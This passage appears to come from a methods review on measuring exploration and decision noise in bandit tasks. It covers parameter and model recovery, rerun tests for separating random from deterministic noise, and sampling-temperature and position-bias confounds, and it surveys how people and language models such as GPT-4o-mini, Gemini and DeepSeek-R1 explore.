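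Suppose the ideal learner starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and payouts have a standard deviation of 4. A first payout of 6 points moves its estimate to 5.2 and cuts its standard deviation to 3.7. The analyst repeats this update for every payout and uses the results to compute $V$, $RU$ and $TU$ before each choice. Because these values come from the ideal learner, the fitted weights describe the agent accurately only to the extent that the agent's beliefs match the learner's.

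The raw size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect on choices. Tomov and colleagues' 31 participants had weights of 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005, where the third is the weight on $V/TU$ and captures uncertainty-scaled variability. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the same equation to 45 people in a version of the task where every machine paid varying amounts, the third weight was 0.88. The difference is probably due to the safe machines in Tomov and colleagues' version. Once a player has tried two of them, $TU$ is close to zero and $V/TU$ is huge, so even a tiny weight has a large effect. It's better to report how much the choice probability changes between two realistic levels of uncertainty.

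The difference in slope between games with two risky machines and games with two safe ones is also worth reporting, because it is a useful check on the weight on $V/TU$ and doesn't require an ideal learner. In the same experiment, the weight was clearly above zero, but the difference in slope was only borderline (p = 0.07).

### Repetition and slips

Some agents tend to repeat their last choice, or to avoid it, regardless of what they have learned. Some occasionally choose in a way that ignores value altogether. If the model has no terms for these habits, they distort the bonus and the noise. With both added, the Horizon Task model becomes

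$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{logistic}\left(\frac{\Delta R+\alpha\,\Delta I+B}{\eta} + b\,\Delta C\right) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

where $\Delta C$ is $+1$ if the last choice was $a$ and $-1$ if it was $b$. A positive $b$ means that the agent tends to repeat itself. The slip rate $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of choices that are pure coin flips.

For the first free choice, the previous choice is the last forced one. If the forced choices come in random order, the last one in a one-versus-three game is the well-known machine three times out of four. An agent with $b=-0.5$, which tends to avoid the machine it just played, will pick the less-known machine 56% of the time when the two look equal, even with no information bonus. With noise of 8, fitting the model without $b$ would give an estimated bonus of about 2 points.

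A tendency to repeat choices can also hide a real uncertainty bonus. In the four-armed task with drifting rewards, where Daw and colleagues had found a negligible bonus, Zhang and colleagues fitted models with and without a repetition term to data from 31 people. Adding the term raised the weight on uncertainty from 0.16, within about one standard deviation of zero, to 0.88, about five standard deviations above zero. People who stay with a machine out of habit stay with one they know well, which looks like a dislike of uncertainty unless the model includes a repetition term.

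Slips are easiest to detect when one option is obviously bad. Suppose an agent has no bonus, noise of 4 and a slip rate of 10%. It will pick a machine that looks 30 points worse about 5% of the time. A model without slips can match that rate only with noise of about 10, but it then predicts that the agent will pick a machine that looks 4 points worse 40% of the time, when the true rate is 29%. Games with large gaps between the machines therefore help to estimate the slip rate, though they provide little information about the bonus.

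Dubois and colleagues added a slip term of this kind to both a UCB model and a Thompson model of people choosing among three options. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* compared twelve models. It fitted UCB, Thompson sampling and a hybrid of the two, each without additions, with slips, with a novelty bonus, and with both.

### Recovering known parameters

A fit always returns numbers, whether or not they mean anything. The standard check is parameter recovery, which *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* breaks into four steps:

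1. Fit the model to the real choices.
2. Simulate agents that have the fitted parameters.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices.
4. Compare the new estimates with the parameters that generated the data.

The simulation should use the same payouts and number of games as the real test. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives beginners worked examples with code.

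Recovery can fail for one parameter and succeed for another. In simulations for *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), the fit recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well when the decision noise was low or moderate. With more noise, the learning rate estimates became biased, and for true learning rates above 0.5 they depended mostly on the noise. The noise estimates had almost no bias. A tester who finds that a language model is very noisy should therefore trust the noise estimate more than the other estimates and test recovery at that noise level.

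These simulations assume that the agent follows the model's equation. A harder check is to simulate agents that follow some other rule, and Zhang and colleagues' online appendix shows that the model can do badly on it. They ran three standard algorithms on the two-armed task and fitted the probit model to each.

| Simulated algorithm | Weight on $V$ | Weight on $RU$ | Weight on $V/TU$ |
|---|---|---|---|
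| UCB | 0.07 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.10 | −0.56 | −0.10 |

The fit correctly finds an information bonus in UCB. But it also gives UCB by far the largest weight on $V/TU$, which is supposed to indicate Thompson sampling, even though UCB makes no random choices given its estimates. For the actual Thompson sampler, that weight is only 0.18, and the sampler appears to avoid uncertainty. Part of the problem may be that this sampler learned how variable the payouts were as it went along, while the ideal learner in the fit treats that as known.

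Zhang and colleagues also fitted a softmax model, with a weight on uncertainty and a repetition term, to epsilon-greedy agents that made 300 choices each. These agents have no information bonus, so the weight on uncertainty should be zero. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the fitted weight went from $-4.5$ to $+27$. The negative values probably arise because the agent keeps choosing the well-sampled arm with the higher estimated value even when the two estimates are nearly equal, which a softmax rule can't explain by value alone. The large positive values seem to come from the division problem described earlier, since at $\varepsilon=0.9$ the choices hardly follow the payouts. The fitted noise rose steadily with $\varepsilon$, as it should.

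UCB agents had the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues varied a constant that makes the bonus larger. The fitted weight on uncertainty was correctly positive at every setting, but it did not grow with the constant (it was 1.8 at the smallest setting and 0.9 at the largest), and the fitted noise more than doubled. Much of the extra directed exploration was therefore fitted as noise.

In the four-armed task, even the sign of UCB's fitted weight on uncertainty was wrong. The weight was about $-10$, so an algorithm that explores because of an information bonus seemed to avoid uncertainty. UCB treats each machine's average as fixed, while the fitted model assumes that the averages drift and that a machine becomes more uncertain the longer it goes unchosen. UCB rarely returned to machines that the fitted model counted as highly uncertain. A language model may also treat the averages as fixed,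 and its negative weight would then reflect a mistake about the task rather than an aversion to uncertainty.

These failures come from tasks in which the agent chooses freely for many rounds, and the first free choice of the Horizon Task avoids much of the problem. A tester using either kind of task should still simulate at least UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy agents, and report the parameter estimates for each. If the language model's estimates resemble those of several algorithms, the fit hasn't identified how the language model explores.

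### Comparing models on held-out choices

A model with more parameters always fits the same data at least as well, so researchers compare models on choices left out of the fit. Zhang and colleagues left out one participant at a time. For people in the two-armed task, a softmax rule with value alone gave the actual choices an average probability of 67.5% (a geometric mean, with chance at 50%). Adding an uncertainty term raised this to 71%, and the probit model reached 72%. Most of the improvement thus came from including uncertainty in some form, and much less from the exact form used.

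A higher score doesn't prove that the agent works the way the winning model does. When the same comparison used choices from the simulated Thompson sampler, the softmax model with an uncertainty bonus (80.3%) slightly beat the probit model (79.9%), although only the probit model contains Thompson sampling as a special case. Researchers use model recovery to find out how often this happens. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 participants from each candidate model, fitted every model to every set and tabulated which one won. If the wrong model often wins on choices from simulated Thompson agents, then a win for that model in real data is weak evidence that the real agent works that way.

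Held-out prediction can also show whether fitted noise contains a pattern. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the first free choice, because a flexible network might find regularities that the logistic model had counted as noise. The networks fit better, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of improvement over guessing from base rates) of 0.31 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the logistic model. But when the networks were given each participant's identity, they still predicted 81.9% of choices at the short horizon and only 75.9% at the long one. The logistic model fitted to each person had almost the same gap, at 79.9% and 73.7%.

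So a poor choice of equation doesn't explain why people seem noisier when they have more choices left. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that something unrecorded, such as attention or boredom, could still explain it. This is less of a problem in tests of language models, because the tester can save every token the model read before it chose.

### A model with several kinds of imperfection

The models so far attribute every departure from the best-looking option to a bonus, a habit or noise. An agent might also plan badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted what a model values together with several ways in which its choices can fall short of those values. Their rule for choosing among $K$ actions is

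$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right]+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from an agent that considers all the remaining rounds, discounting later rewards by a factor $\delta$, and $p_{\text{one}}$ comes from an agent that looks only one step ahead. $\omega$ is the share of choices that are short-sighted. Within each mode, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta q + b)$ if it repeats the last action and $\exp(\beta q)$ otherwise, where $q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ is precision, the inverse of decision noise.

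Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight language models in three games about sharing money and protecting the environment. In each of up to five rounds, the model and a scripted partner each chose a number from 0 to 10. A small contribution could mean that the model cared little about its partner, that it discounted future benefits or that it failed to plan. The researchers therefore estimated all the parameters together, so that uncertainty about one carried over to the others.

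Their design also helped to separate parameters that are easily confused in a fit. They made the preference weights sum to one, because doubling every weight has the same effect on choices as doubling the precision. (The Horizon Task model avoids the same problem by fixing the weight on $\Delta R$ at one.) In each game, they also ran 100 of the 500 scenarios ten times each. These repeats help distinguish an imprecise agent, which varies mainly among actions of similar value, from a slipping agent, which sometimes picks a terrible one. When they tested predictions on held-out scenarios, they kept all repeats of a scenario together, since otherwise the model would have been tested on scenarios used to fit it.

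The full choice model predicted held-out choices better than restricted versions or a version that assumed optimal planning. Abels and colleagues could also roughly check the fitted preference weights, because they had told the language models what to value. Across the three games, the correlation between instructed and fitted weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. But when they told the models to care only about the environment, the average fitted weight on the environment was 0.88 in one game, 0.99 in another and 0.42 in the third. Either the models followed the instruction less closely in the third game or the fitted weight was inaccurate, and the correlation is not enough to tell which.

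Their model has no information bonus, because the prompts disclosed the rules and the partner's strategy and so left little to learn. Adding an information bonus to $q$ would make it a model of exploration, and the planning terms would then matter for the Horizon Task. An agent whose bonus is the same at both horizons may not value useful information, or it may not look ahead to the choices where it could use that information. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could add games that state every payout in advance but in which a poor first choice leads to better ones later. An agent that also fails these games has a problem with planning, and its flat bonus reveals little about whether it values information.

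## Ruling out sampling settings, position bias and other false noise

A language model that makes no random choices can still get a high estimate of decision noise. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the Horizon Task and six other psychology experiments on 35 language models, with the sampling temperature set to zero so that responses would be deterministic. Most of the best-known models explored less than people, but LLaMA-2-70-chat scored above the human average for random exploration.

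This can happen because the noise estimate includes the effect of anything the choice model leaves out. For example, an agent might look only at the latest payout from each machine and pick the machine with the higher one. In the two-versus-two games, the latest payouts often rank the machines differently from the averages. When one machine's observed average is 4 points lower, the agent still picks it in about 31% of games, and when it is 8 points lower, in about 16%. The standard model fits this pattern with a decision noise of about 4.5 points, although the agent would make the same choice every time it saw the same game.

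Four sources of apparent noise are common in tests of language models.

| Source | What happens when the tester repeats the prompt | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in token sampling | The choice changes | Read the token probabilities or change the temperature |
| Bias from option order or labels | The choice stays the same | Swap the order and the labels separately |
| Invalid answers | Some answers name no option | Count them separately from choices |
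| A consistent habit the choice model omits | The choice stays the same | Find the pattern and add a term for it |

Token sampling produces real randomness, but an operator can often change it with a setting. Biases, habits and invalid answers can make an agent's choices look random when they aren't.

### The rerun test

Suppose a model picks the less-known machine in 70 of 100 matched games. The games have the same gap between average payouts, number of payouts from each machine and horizon, but differ in the individual payouts, their order and the machines' labels. The rerun test shows how much of the variation in the model's choices is random.

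1. Save everything the model reads before its first free choice in each game.
2. Send each saved context to the model 20 times, in a new conversation each time, with the same settings and no fixed random seed.
3. Shuffle the 2,000 calls, so that the reruns of each game are spread over the whole session.
4. For each game, compute the share of valid answers that pick the less-known machine.
5. Compare these shares across the games.

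If 70 games give the less-known machine in all 20 reruns and the other 30 never do, the choices are deterministic, and some difference between the games explains the variation. If every game gives it in about 14 of 20 reruns, the variation is choice noise. (Chance alone would put most games between 10 and 18.)

Real results may fall in between. If $p_i$ is the probability of picking the less-known machine in game $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all games, then

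$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{random}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{deterministic}}.$$

Suppose the agent always picks the less-known machine in half the games, never picks it in a tenth of them, and picks it half the time in the rest. The overall rate is again 70%, so the total variation is 0.21. The random part is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$, or 48% of the total. If the agent picks the less-known machine in $k$ of a game's $n$ reruns, the tester can estimate the random part by averaging $k(n-k)/(n(n-1))$ over the games, which corrects for the small number of reruns.

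The reruns also give an upper limit on any choice model's accuracy. The best a model can do is predict the more likely choice in each game, so its accuracy is at most the average across games of the larger of $p_i$ and $1-p_i$. That limit is 80% in the mixed example. If the limit were 95% and the fitted model predicted only 75% of choices, much of its estimated decision noise would come from predictable patterns that the model left out.

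Twenty identical answers in one game are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true switching rate of up to about 14%. Identical answers across 100 games are much stronger evidence, but they don't show why the model chose as it did. A UCB agent and an agent that always takes the first-listed machine would both give the same answer every time. If the choices do vary, the tester still has to check whether the variation grows with uncertainty, by comparing the random part between games that have the same value gap but high or low total uncertainty.

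The reruns must start from the same context, because repeating a whole task from the beginning mixes randomness in the model's choices with luck in the results it sees. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models repeatedly chose which of two peers to give work to. Even when one peer succeeded 10% of the time and the other 50%, models often gave nearly all the work to the worse peer after misleading early results. If different runs settle on different peers, the model looks inconsistent across runs, even if its choices within each run hardly vary.

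Shuffling the calls matters because a model's output distribution may shift over time even under identical settings, as *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns. If the tester ran all the one-choice games in the morning and all the six-choice games at night, such a shift could look like an effect of the horizon.

Stable answers on one task also don't reliably predict stable answers on another. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three calls for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses rather than between repeated calls for the same response. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions ten times per condition. The median share of answers that matched a model's most common answer ranged from 63% to 84% across questions.

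### The same test in people

Wang and Wilson ran a version of this test on people. They showed each participant every Horizon Task game twice, several minutes apart, without saying that the games repeated. They analysed data from 65 students, who each saw about 65 pairs of games. If someone picks the lower-paying machine with probability $p$ and all their variability is random, their two choices should differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% for $p=0.3$. If the game alone determines the choice, the two should never differ.

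The students fell between these predictions. A fitted model attributed about 14% of the variability to deterministic responses to the game (95% interval, 5% to 29%). The remaining 86% is an upper limit on the random share, because researchers cannot return a person to the same state. Where the students looked, or what they remembered from earlier games, may have changed between showings. In simulations, the fit also tended to underestimate deterministic noise by about 32%.

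Both kinds of noise rose by a similar proportion with the horizon. Wang and Wilson suggest that the students gave less weight to the payouts when they had more choices left, which would make every other influence on the choice relatively larger. Fitted noise can therefore rise because people pay less attention to reward, without any added randomness.

Luo and colleagues checked whether habits carried over from earlier games could explain why their neural networks predicted long-horizon choices less well. When they used only each person's first game, the networks predicted 82.8% of choices at the short horizon and 75.3% at the long one. Networks that carried information forward from earlier games also predicted long-horizon choices less well, by 5.4 percentage points. In the six-choice games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained, which is what one would expect if the variability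 helps people explore.

The rerun test on a language model is stronger evidence than either human study, because the saved context contains everything the model read. If the model's choice changes on a rerun, the cause must be the sampler or the system running the model.

### Why a reasoning model needs its whole trace rerun

A tester may not need to rerun a model 20 times if it answers immediately, because its token probabilities show how often it would make each choice. If the next token is "F" with probability 0.63 and "J" with probability 0.27, the model would choose machine F in 70% of its valid answers at temperature 1. The tester should add up the probabilities of different tokens that give the same answer, such as a letter with and without a space before it. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so testers have to rerun their models instead.

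For a model that reasons first, the probability of an answer depends on all the reasoning traces it might write:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace} \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, trace}).$$

Suppose 70% of a model's traces argue for F and 30% for J, and the model follows its trace 99% of the time. After any one trace, the model would seem to have almost no noise, judging by the final token probabilities. But if the tester reran the model from the prompt, it would choose F only about 70% of the time, because nearly all the randomness enters while the model is writing the trace.

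Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measured how the distribution of answers changes during reasoning in sixteen open-weight models. They stopped reasoning traces at several points and sampled new continuations from each point. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 became more likely later in the reasoning. A tester could use this method to find where in the trace a bandit choice becomes fixed. To measure all the variation, however, the tester would need to start the reruns before the first reasoning token.

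*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), a study of strategic games, used the most likely token when models answered immediately. It tested three temperatures when models reasoned first, because sampling could affect the reasoning behind the choice.

### What the sampling temperature changes

When a language model answers without reasoning first, temperature scales the decision noise in the Horizon Task model. If the noise is $\eta$ at temperature 1, it is $T\eta$ at temperature $T$, while the information bonus $\alpha$, measured in points, stays the same. A machine with a 70% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 has an 84% chance at 0.5 and a 60% chance at 2. If the fitted bonus changes with temperature, that is a reason to suspect the fit. This doesn't apply to reasoning models, because temperature also changes their reasoning traces.

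Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this order depends partly on the batch size in systems that process many requests together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on one fixed prompt under five batch conditions. In a batch of 8, the output diverged from the original at token 58, while the outputs from the other batches matched the original.

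These differences can grow over long reasoning traces. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics test had a standard deviation across the combinations of about 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

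Commercial models also differ in how stable they are at temperature zero. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus gave nearly identical marks when it scored the same bar-exam material three times, while marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied. A tester should therefore repeat the rerun test at temperature zero to see how much variation remains without sampling.

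This isn't always possible, since several frontier models now reject non-default sampling settings, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The tester can still use the default setting, which most users of those models also get.

Temperature often has less effect on exploration than other parts of the setup. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents divided a limited number of noisy measurements between re-testing old candidates and trying new ones. Running them at temperature 1.0 changed the share of re-tests by 0.3 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning reduced that share by 7.5 to 12.4 points in the two models tested.

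*Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) found a similar pattern in much older models. It tested three OpenAI models on the Horizon Task at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In one-choice games, regret was lowest at temperature zero. In six-choice games, regret started higher at higher temperatures but then fell more steeply. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the temperature. Letting the models reason before choosing lowered regret, while a prompt that mentioned step-by-step thinking but required an immediate choice raised it.

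Loya and colleagues interpreted the falling regret as a human-like balance between exploration and exploitation. But an agent that chooses at random early on also learns about both machines, so its regret can fall without any information seeking. They also compared prompts at the temperature where each model's regret fell most steeply, which made a human-like pattern easier to find.

### Option order and option names

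Shuffling the options stops a position bias from always favouring the same one, but the bias still affects each choice. Suppose an agent has no noise and gives the first-listed of two machines 6 extra points. If the tester shuffles the machines but leaves position out of the model, the agent will seem to choose at random when one machine looks 4 points worse, because it picks that machine whenever it is listed first, which is half the time. It will never pick a machine that looks 8 points worse.

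The tester can measure position bias by showing each game in both orders and comparing the log-odds of choosing the same machine. If the model picks it 88% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, the log-odds are about 2 and −1. Their average, 0.5, is the preference for the machine itself, which corresponds to a 62% chance of choosing it without position bias. Half their difference, 1.5, is the bias toward the first position. With more options, the tester can move one option through every position, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does with the correct answer to multiple-choice questions.

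The tester should swap the labels separately from the positions, because a model that prefers "machine A" may be responding to either the letter or the position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models choosing from large sets of options favoured early positions even when the index numbers were reversed, so the order was the main cause. Models in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) strongly preferred certain card decks before seeing any results. Periodically shuffling the decks reduced the effect of prompt order but didn't remove it.

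Meaningful names can have an even larger effect. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The researchers named the arms with random strings, words such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or other terms that suggested good or bad rewards. In the misleading version, they swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

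The table gives regret for the rank names in the plain bandit scenario, where each arm gave a fixed reward. A regret of 0 means perfect play, and 1 means choosing the worst arm every time. The UCB algorithm, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

| Model | Random strings | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
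| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Qwen3-32B explored about as effectively as UCB when the names were random strings, but it often stayed with the worst arm when that arm was called "Highest". A choice model that included only payouts could not explain this. Depending on how the tester assigned the names, the effect could look like noise, a habit or a lack of interest in information. It may also come from a reasonable expectation about reward, since names usually mean something outside a laboratory.

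Austin and colleagues also found that negative rewards led to much more exploration than positive ones. A tester should therefore use neutral names and positive rewards in the main test, then vary each separately. The size of these effects is uncertain because each main condition had only 10 runs. The study also measured regret and the number of arms tried, but not an information bonus or decision noise.

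### When the models look rigid at every setting

Several of these problems appear in one study of apparently rigid choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y under four sampler settings. They ran each condition 200 times, with 100 choices per run.

When both planets gave rewards 25% of the time, the models almost always chose planet X first. At temperature zero, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of its runs. The models switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices. When X gave rewards 75% of the time and Y 25%, they chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. Choices stayed rigid in nearly every setting, but Gemini at temperature 2 switched after 51% of unrewarded choices when X was the better planet.

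The four settings are less varied than they seem. Two of them used a top-p of 0.5, which limits the sampler to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.5. Each answer was a single token, X or Y, so that limit would usually leave only the more likely one. Sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 0.5 was therefore probably almost the same as sampling at temperature zero.

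Averaging over runs can also make these rigid models look noisy. At temperature zero with equal payouts, Gemini chose planet X 61% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 44 percentage points. Most runs strongly favoured one planet, and early payouts largely determined which one.

Wang and colleagues then fitted a learning model with an inverse temperature, which is high when decision noise is low. They capped it at 5, and nearly every estimate was above 4.98. They argue that this reflects deterministic choices, but an estimate at the cap shows only that the best-fitting value is 5 or more. If the fit codes rewards as 0 and 1, an agent at the cap would choose the planet with the higher estimated value only 62% of the time when the two values differ by 0.1. The true inverse temperature could be 10 or 100, and sampler settings could change it without affecting the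 estimate. The cap may also have distorted the low learning rates they report.

The fitted model had no term for uncertainty or repetition, so it can't distinguish an agent that repeats choices out of habit from one that avoids the less-known planet or one that closely follows its payout estimates. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such terms to find out whether the high fitted estimates come from a poor choice of model. The prompt also always named X first, and X was always the better planet when the payouts differed. The models' initial preference for X therefore helped them in those cases, and the design can't show whether they preferred the letter or its position.

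Invalid answers complicate the exception. Gemini's rewarded rounds fell from about 74 to 50 in 100 at temperature 2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to about 2% invalid answers, which were scored as failures, but 2 invalid rounds in 100 can account for at most 2 lost rewards. Gemini also chose X in only 65% of rounds, but that should still have earned about 57 rewards, so invalid answers may have been more common in this setting. A tester should check whether invalid answers are more common when one option looks better, then report them for each condition and leave them out of the choice model.

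The low switching rates are still good evidence of rigid behaviour, because they don't depend on the fitted model. To check the fit, the tester can simulate an agent with the estimated parameters and compare its choices with the real ones. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) did this for a game in which players decided whether to work. The simulated agents fitted to DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 became steadily more likely to work, while the real models almost never chose to work. For the planet task, the same check would show whether an agent with an inverse temperature of 5 switches as rarely after a loss as the language models did.

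## What language models have done in bandit tests

Binz and Schulz (2023) ran the Horizon Task, a bandit game, on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 did better than people but, unlike them, showed no sign of directed exploration. Most of the best-known models tested in CogBench also explored less than people.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tested whether models explore enough to find the best arm. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 ordinary bandit tasks with many prompts. The models usually failed by dropping the best arm early and never choosing it again. GPT-4 with the basic prompt did this in more than 60% of runs. In some set-ups, the models failed instead by spreading their choices almost evenly and never settling on an arm.

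Only GPT-4 explored well enough, and only with one prompt. That prompt hinted that it should balance exploring and exploiting, asked it to reason step by step, and gave it a count and an average for each arm instead of the raw list of results. Step-by-step reasoning over the raw list wasn't enough. Because GPT-4 didn't have to calculate the counts and averages itself, some of the other failures may have come from errors in counting or averaging rather than from a missing information bonus. The experiment also can't show what kind of exploration GPT-4 used when it succeeded.

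### Two human experiments repeated on language models

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same choice models to people and to language models, which allows a more direct comparison. One task was a version of Gershman's two-armed task in which both machines give varying rewards, played as 20 games of 10 rounds each. The other was the four-armed task with drifting rewards, played as a single game of 300 rounds.

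The human data came from two earlier experiments. The 45 people in the two-armed task received a fixed $1.50. The 31 people in the four-armed task were men, mostly university students, in the placebo session of a drug study. They received 270 euros plus a bonus of 30 to 50 euros that depended on their points. The two groups therefore differed in both makeup and incentives.

The main runs took place between March and August 2025 and used six models:

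- GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google
- DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek

In every round, the prompt listed the model's earlier choices and payouts. "Thinking" here means writing out reasoning before choosing. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either to think out loud or to answer with only a number. The other three models have built-in reasoning, which the researchers could switch on or off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and set to high or low in o3-mini.

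One of Gemini's printed answers shows directed exploration in this task. Machine 1 had given rewards of −8 and −6, and machine 2 had given −8, 0 and −9. The model correctly calculated averages of −7 and −5.67, then chose machine 1, which it had played less, to get a better estimate of its average. In a printed answer from DeepSeek, the model compared averages of 8.5 and 10 and chose the machine with the higher one. That machine was also the less-known of the two, but this did not appear in its written reasoning.

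### Thinking and the stable two-armed task

The next table gives estimates from the softmax model with terms for uncertainty and repetition. The uncertainty weight is the number of reward points that each extra point of standard deviation adds to a machine's appeal, so a positive weight means an information bonus. Decision noise is also in points. In cells with two numbers, the first is without thinking and the second is with thinking, except for o3-mini, where they are for low and high thinking.

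| Agent | Uncertainty weight | Decision noise | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | 4.9 → 3.4 | 13.5 → 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | 3.8 → 3.4 | 11.0 → 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 10.9 → 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 → 1.10 | 6.6 → 2.2 | 19.7 → 15.7 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 → 2.56 | 2.6 → 2.4 | 11.9 → 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (always thinks) | 3.61 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
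| People | 1.08 | 2.3 | 11.3 |

Thinking raised the uncertainty weight in all five comparisons. It barely changed GPT-4o-mini's weight, but it raised the weights of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 from slightly below zero to well above the human average. These are the most convincing cases, because the model and task stayed the same and only the last instruction changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's weight was 0.74 higher with built-in reasoning than without it, but this evidence is weaker because the difference is only about two standard deviations of the estimate.

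Zhang and colleagues conclude in the journal version that thinking models explore about as much as people in this task, both randomly and in a directed way. That is a fair description of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but DeepSeek-R1's weight is more than three times the human average. People's weights vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.85, and DeepSeek-R1 is about three standard deviations above the mean. Repeated runs of a single model vary much less, so a model that matches the human average behaves like one fairly typical person and doesn't reproduce the range of strategies in a group.

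Predictions of held-out choices support the claim that thinking changed how the models responded to uncertainty. For DeepSeek-V3 without thinking, a choice model using only estimated value gave the actual choices an average probability of 72.5%, and adding uncertainty raised this only to 72.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, adding uncertainty raised this probability from 70% to 77%, and adding a repetition term raised it to 82%. The thinking model's choices therefore had a pattern that estimated value could not explain.

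More directed exploration did not mean better play. DeepSeek-V3 without thinking had the lowest regret in the table, followed closely by Gemini 2.0 Flash without thinking. Both had slightly negative uncertainty weights, and both had lower regret than UCB (14.7). In a ten-round game, an agent has little time to benefit from what it learns.

The prompts also began by telling the model it was "a real human agent". A thinking model might respond by working out how a person would play, based on what it has read about human behaviour. The fitted weights could still be correct, but the instruction makes the resemblance to people less informative about how the models explore under an ordinary prompt. Rerunning the task without that line would be an easy check.

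The probit model has a separate term for uncertainty-scaled variability, $V/TU$, and thinking models also had large weights on it. The weight rose from 0.32 to 2.11 in Gemini 2.5 Flash when thinking was on, and it was 1.95 in DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.88 in people. A Thompson sampler's weight should be 1, so these large weights don't show that thinking models behave like Thompson samplers. If both machines are equally uncertain and one looks better by half the total uncertainty, a Thompson sampler picks the better-looking machine 69% of the time, and a person with the average fitted weights does so about 67% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's weight implies 84%, so it varies its choices less than Thompson sampling would. The same fit also gave UCB a large weight on this term, so DeepSeek-R1's high weight is poor evidence of uncertainty-scaled variability.

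### The drifting four-armed task

In the four-armed task, every language model had a negative uncertainty weight, with or without thinking. The numbers in the table come from the same choice model as before and are in the same order.

| Agent | Uncertainty weight | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −8.0 → −10.5 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.1 → −2.8 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
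| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.2 → −2.9 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| o3-mini | −6.6 → −4.2 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (always thinks) | −2.5 | 1,532 |
| People | 0.9 | 1,509 |
| UCB | −10.0 | 2,308 |

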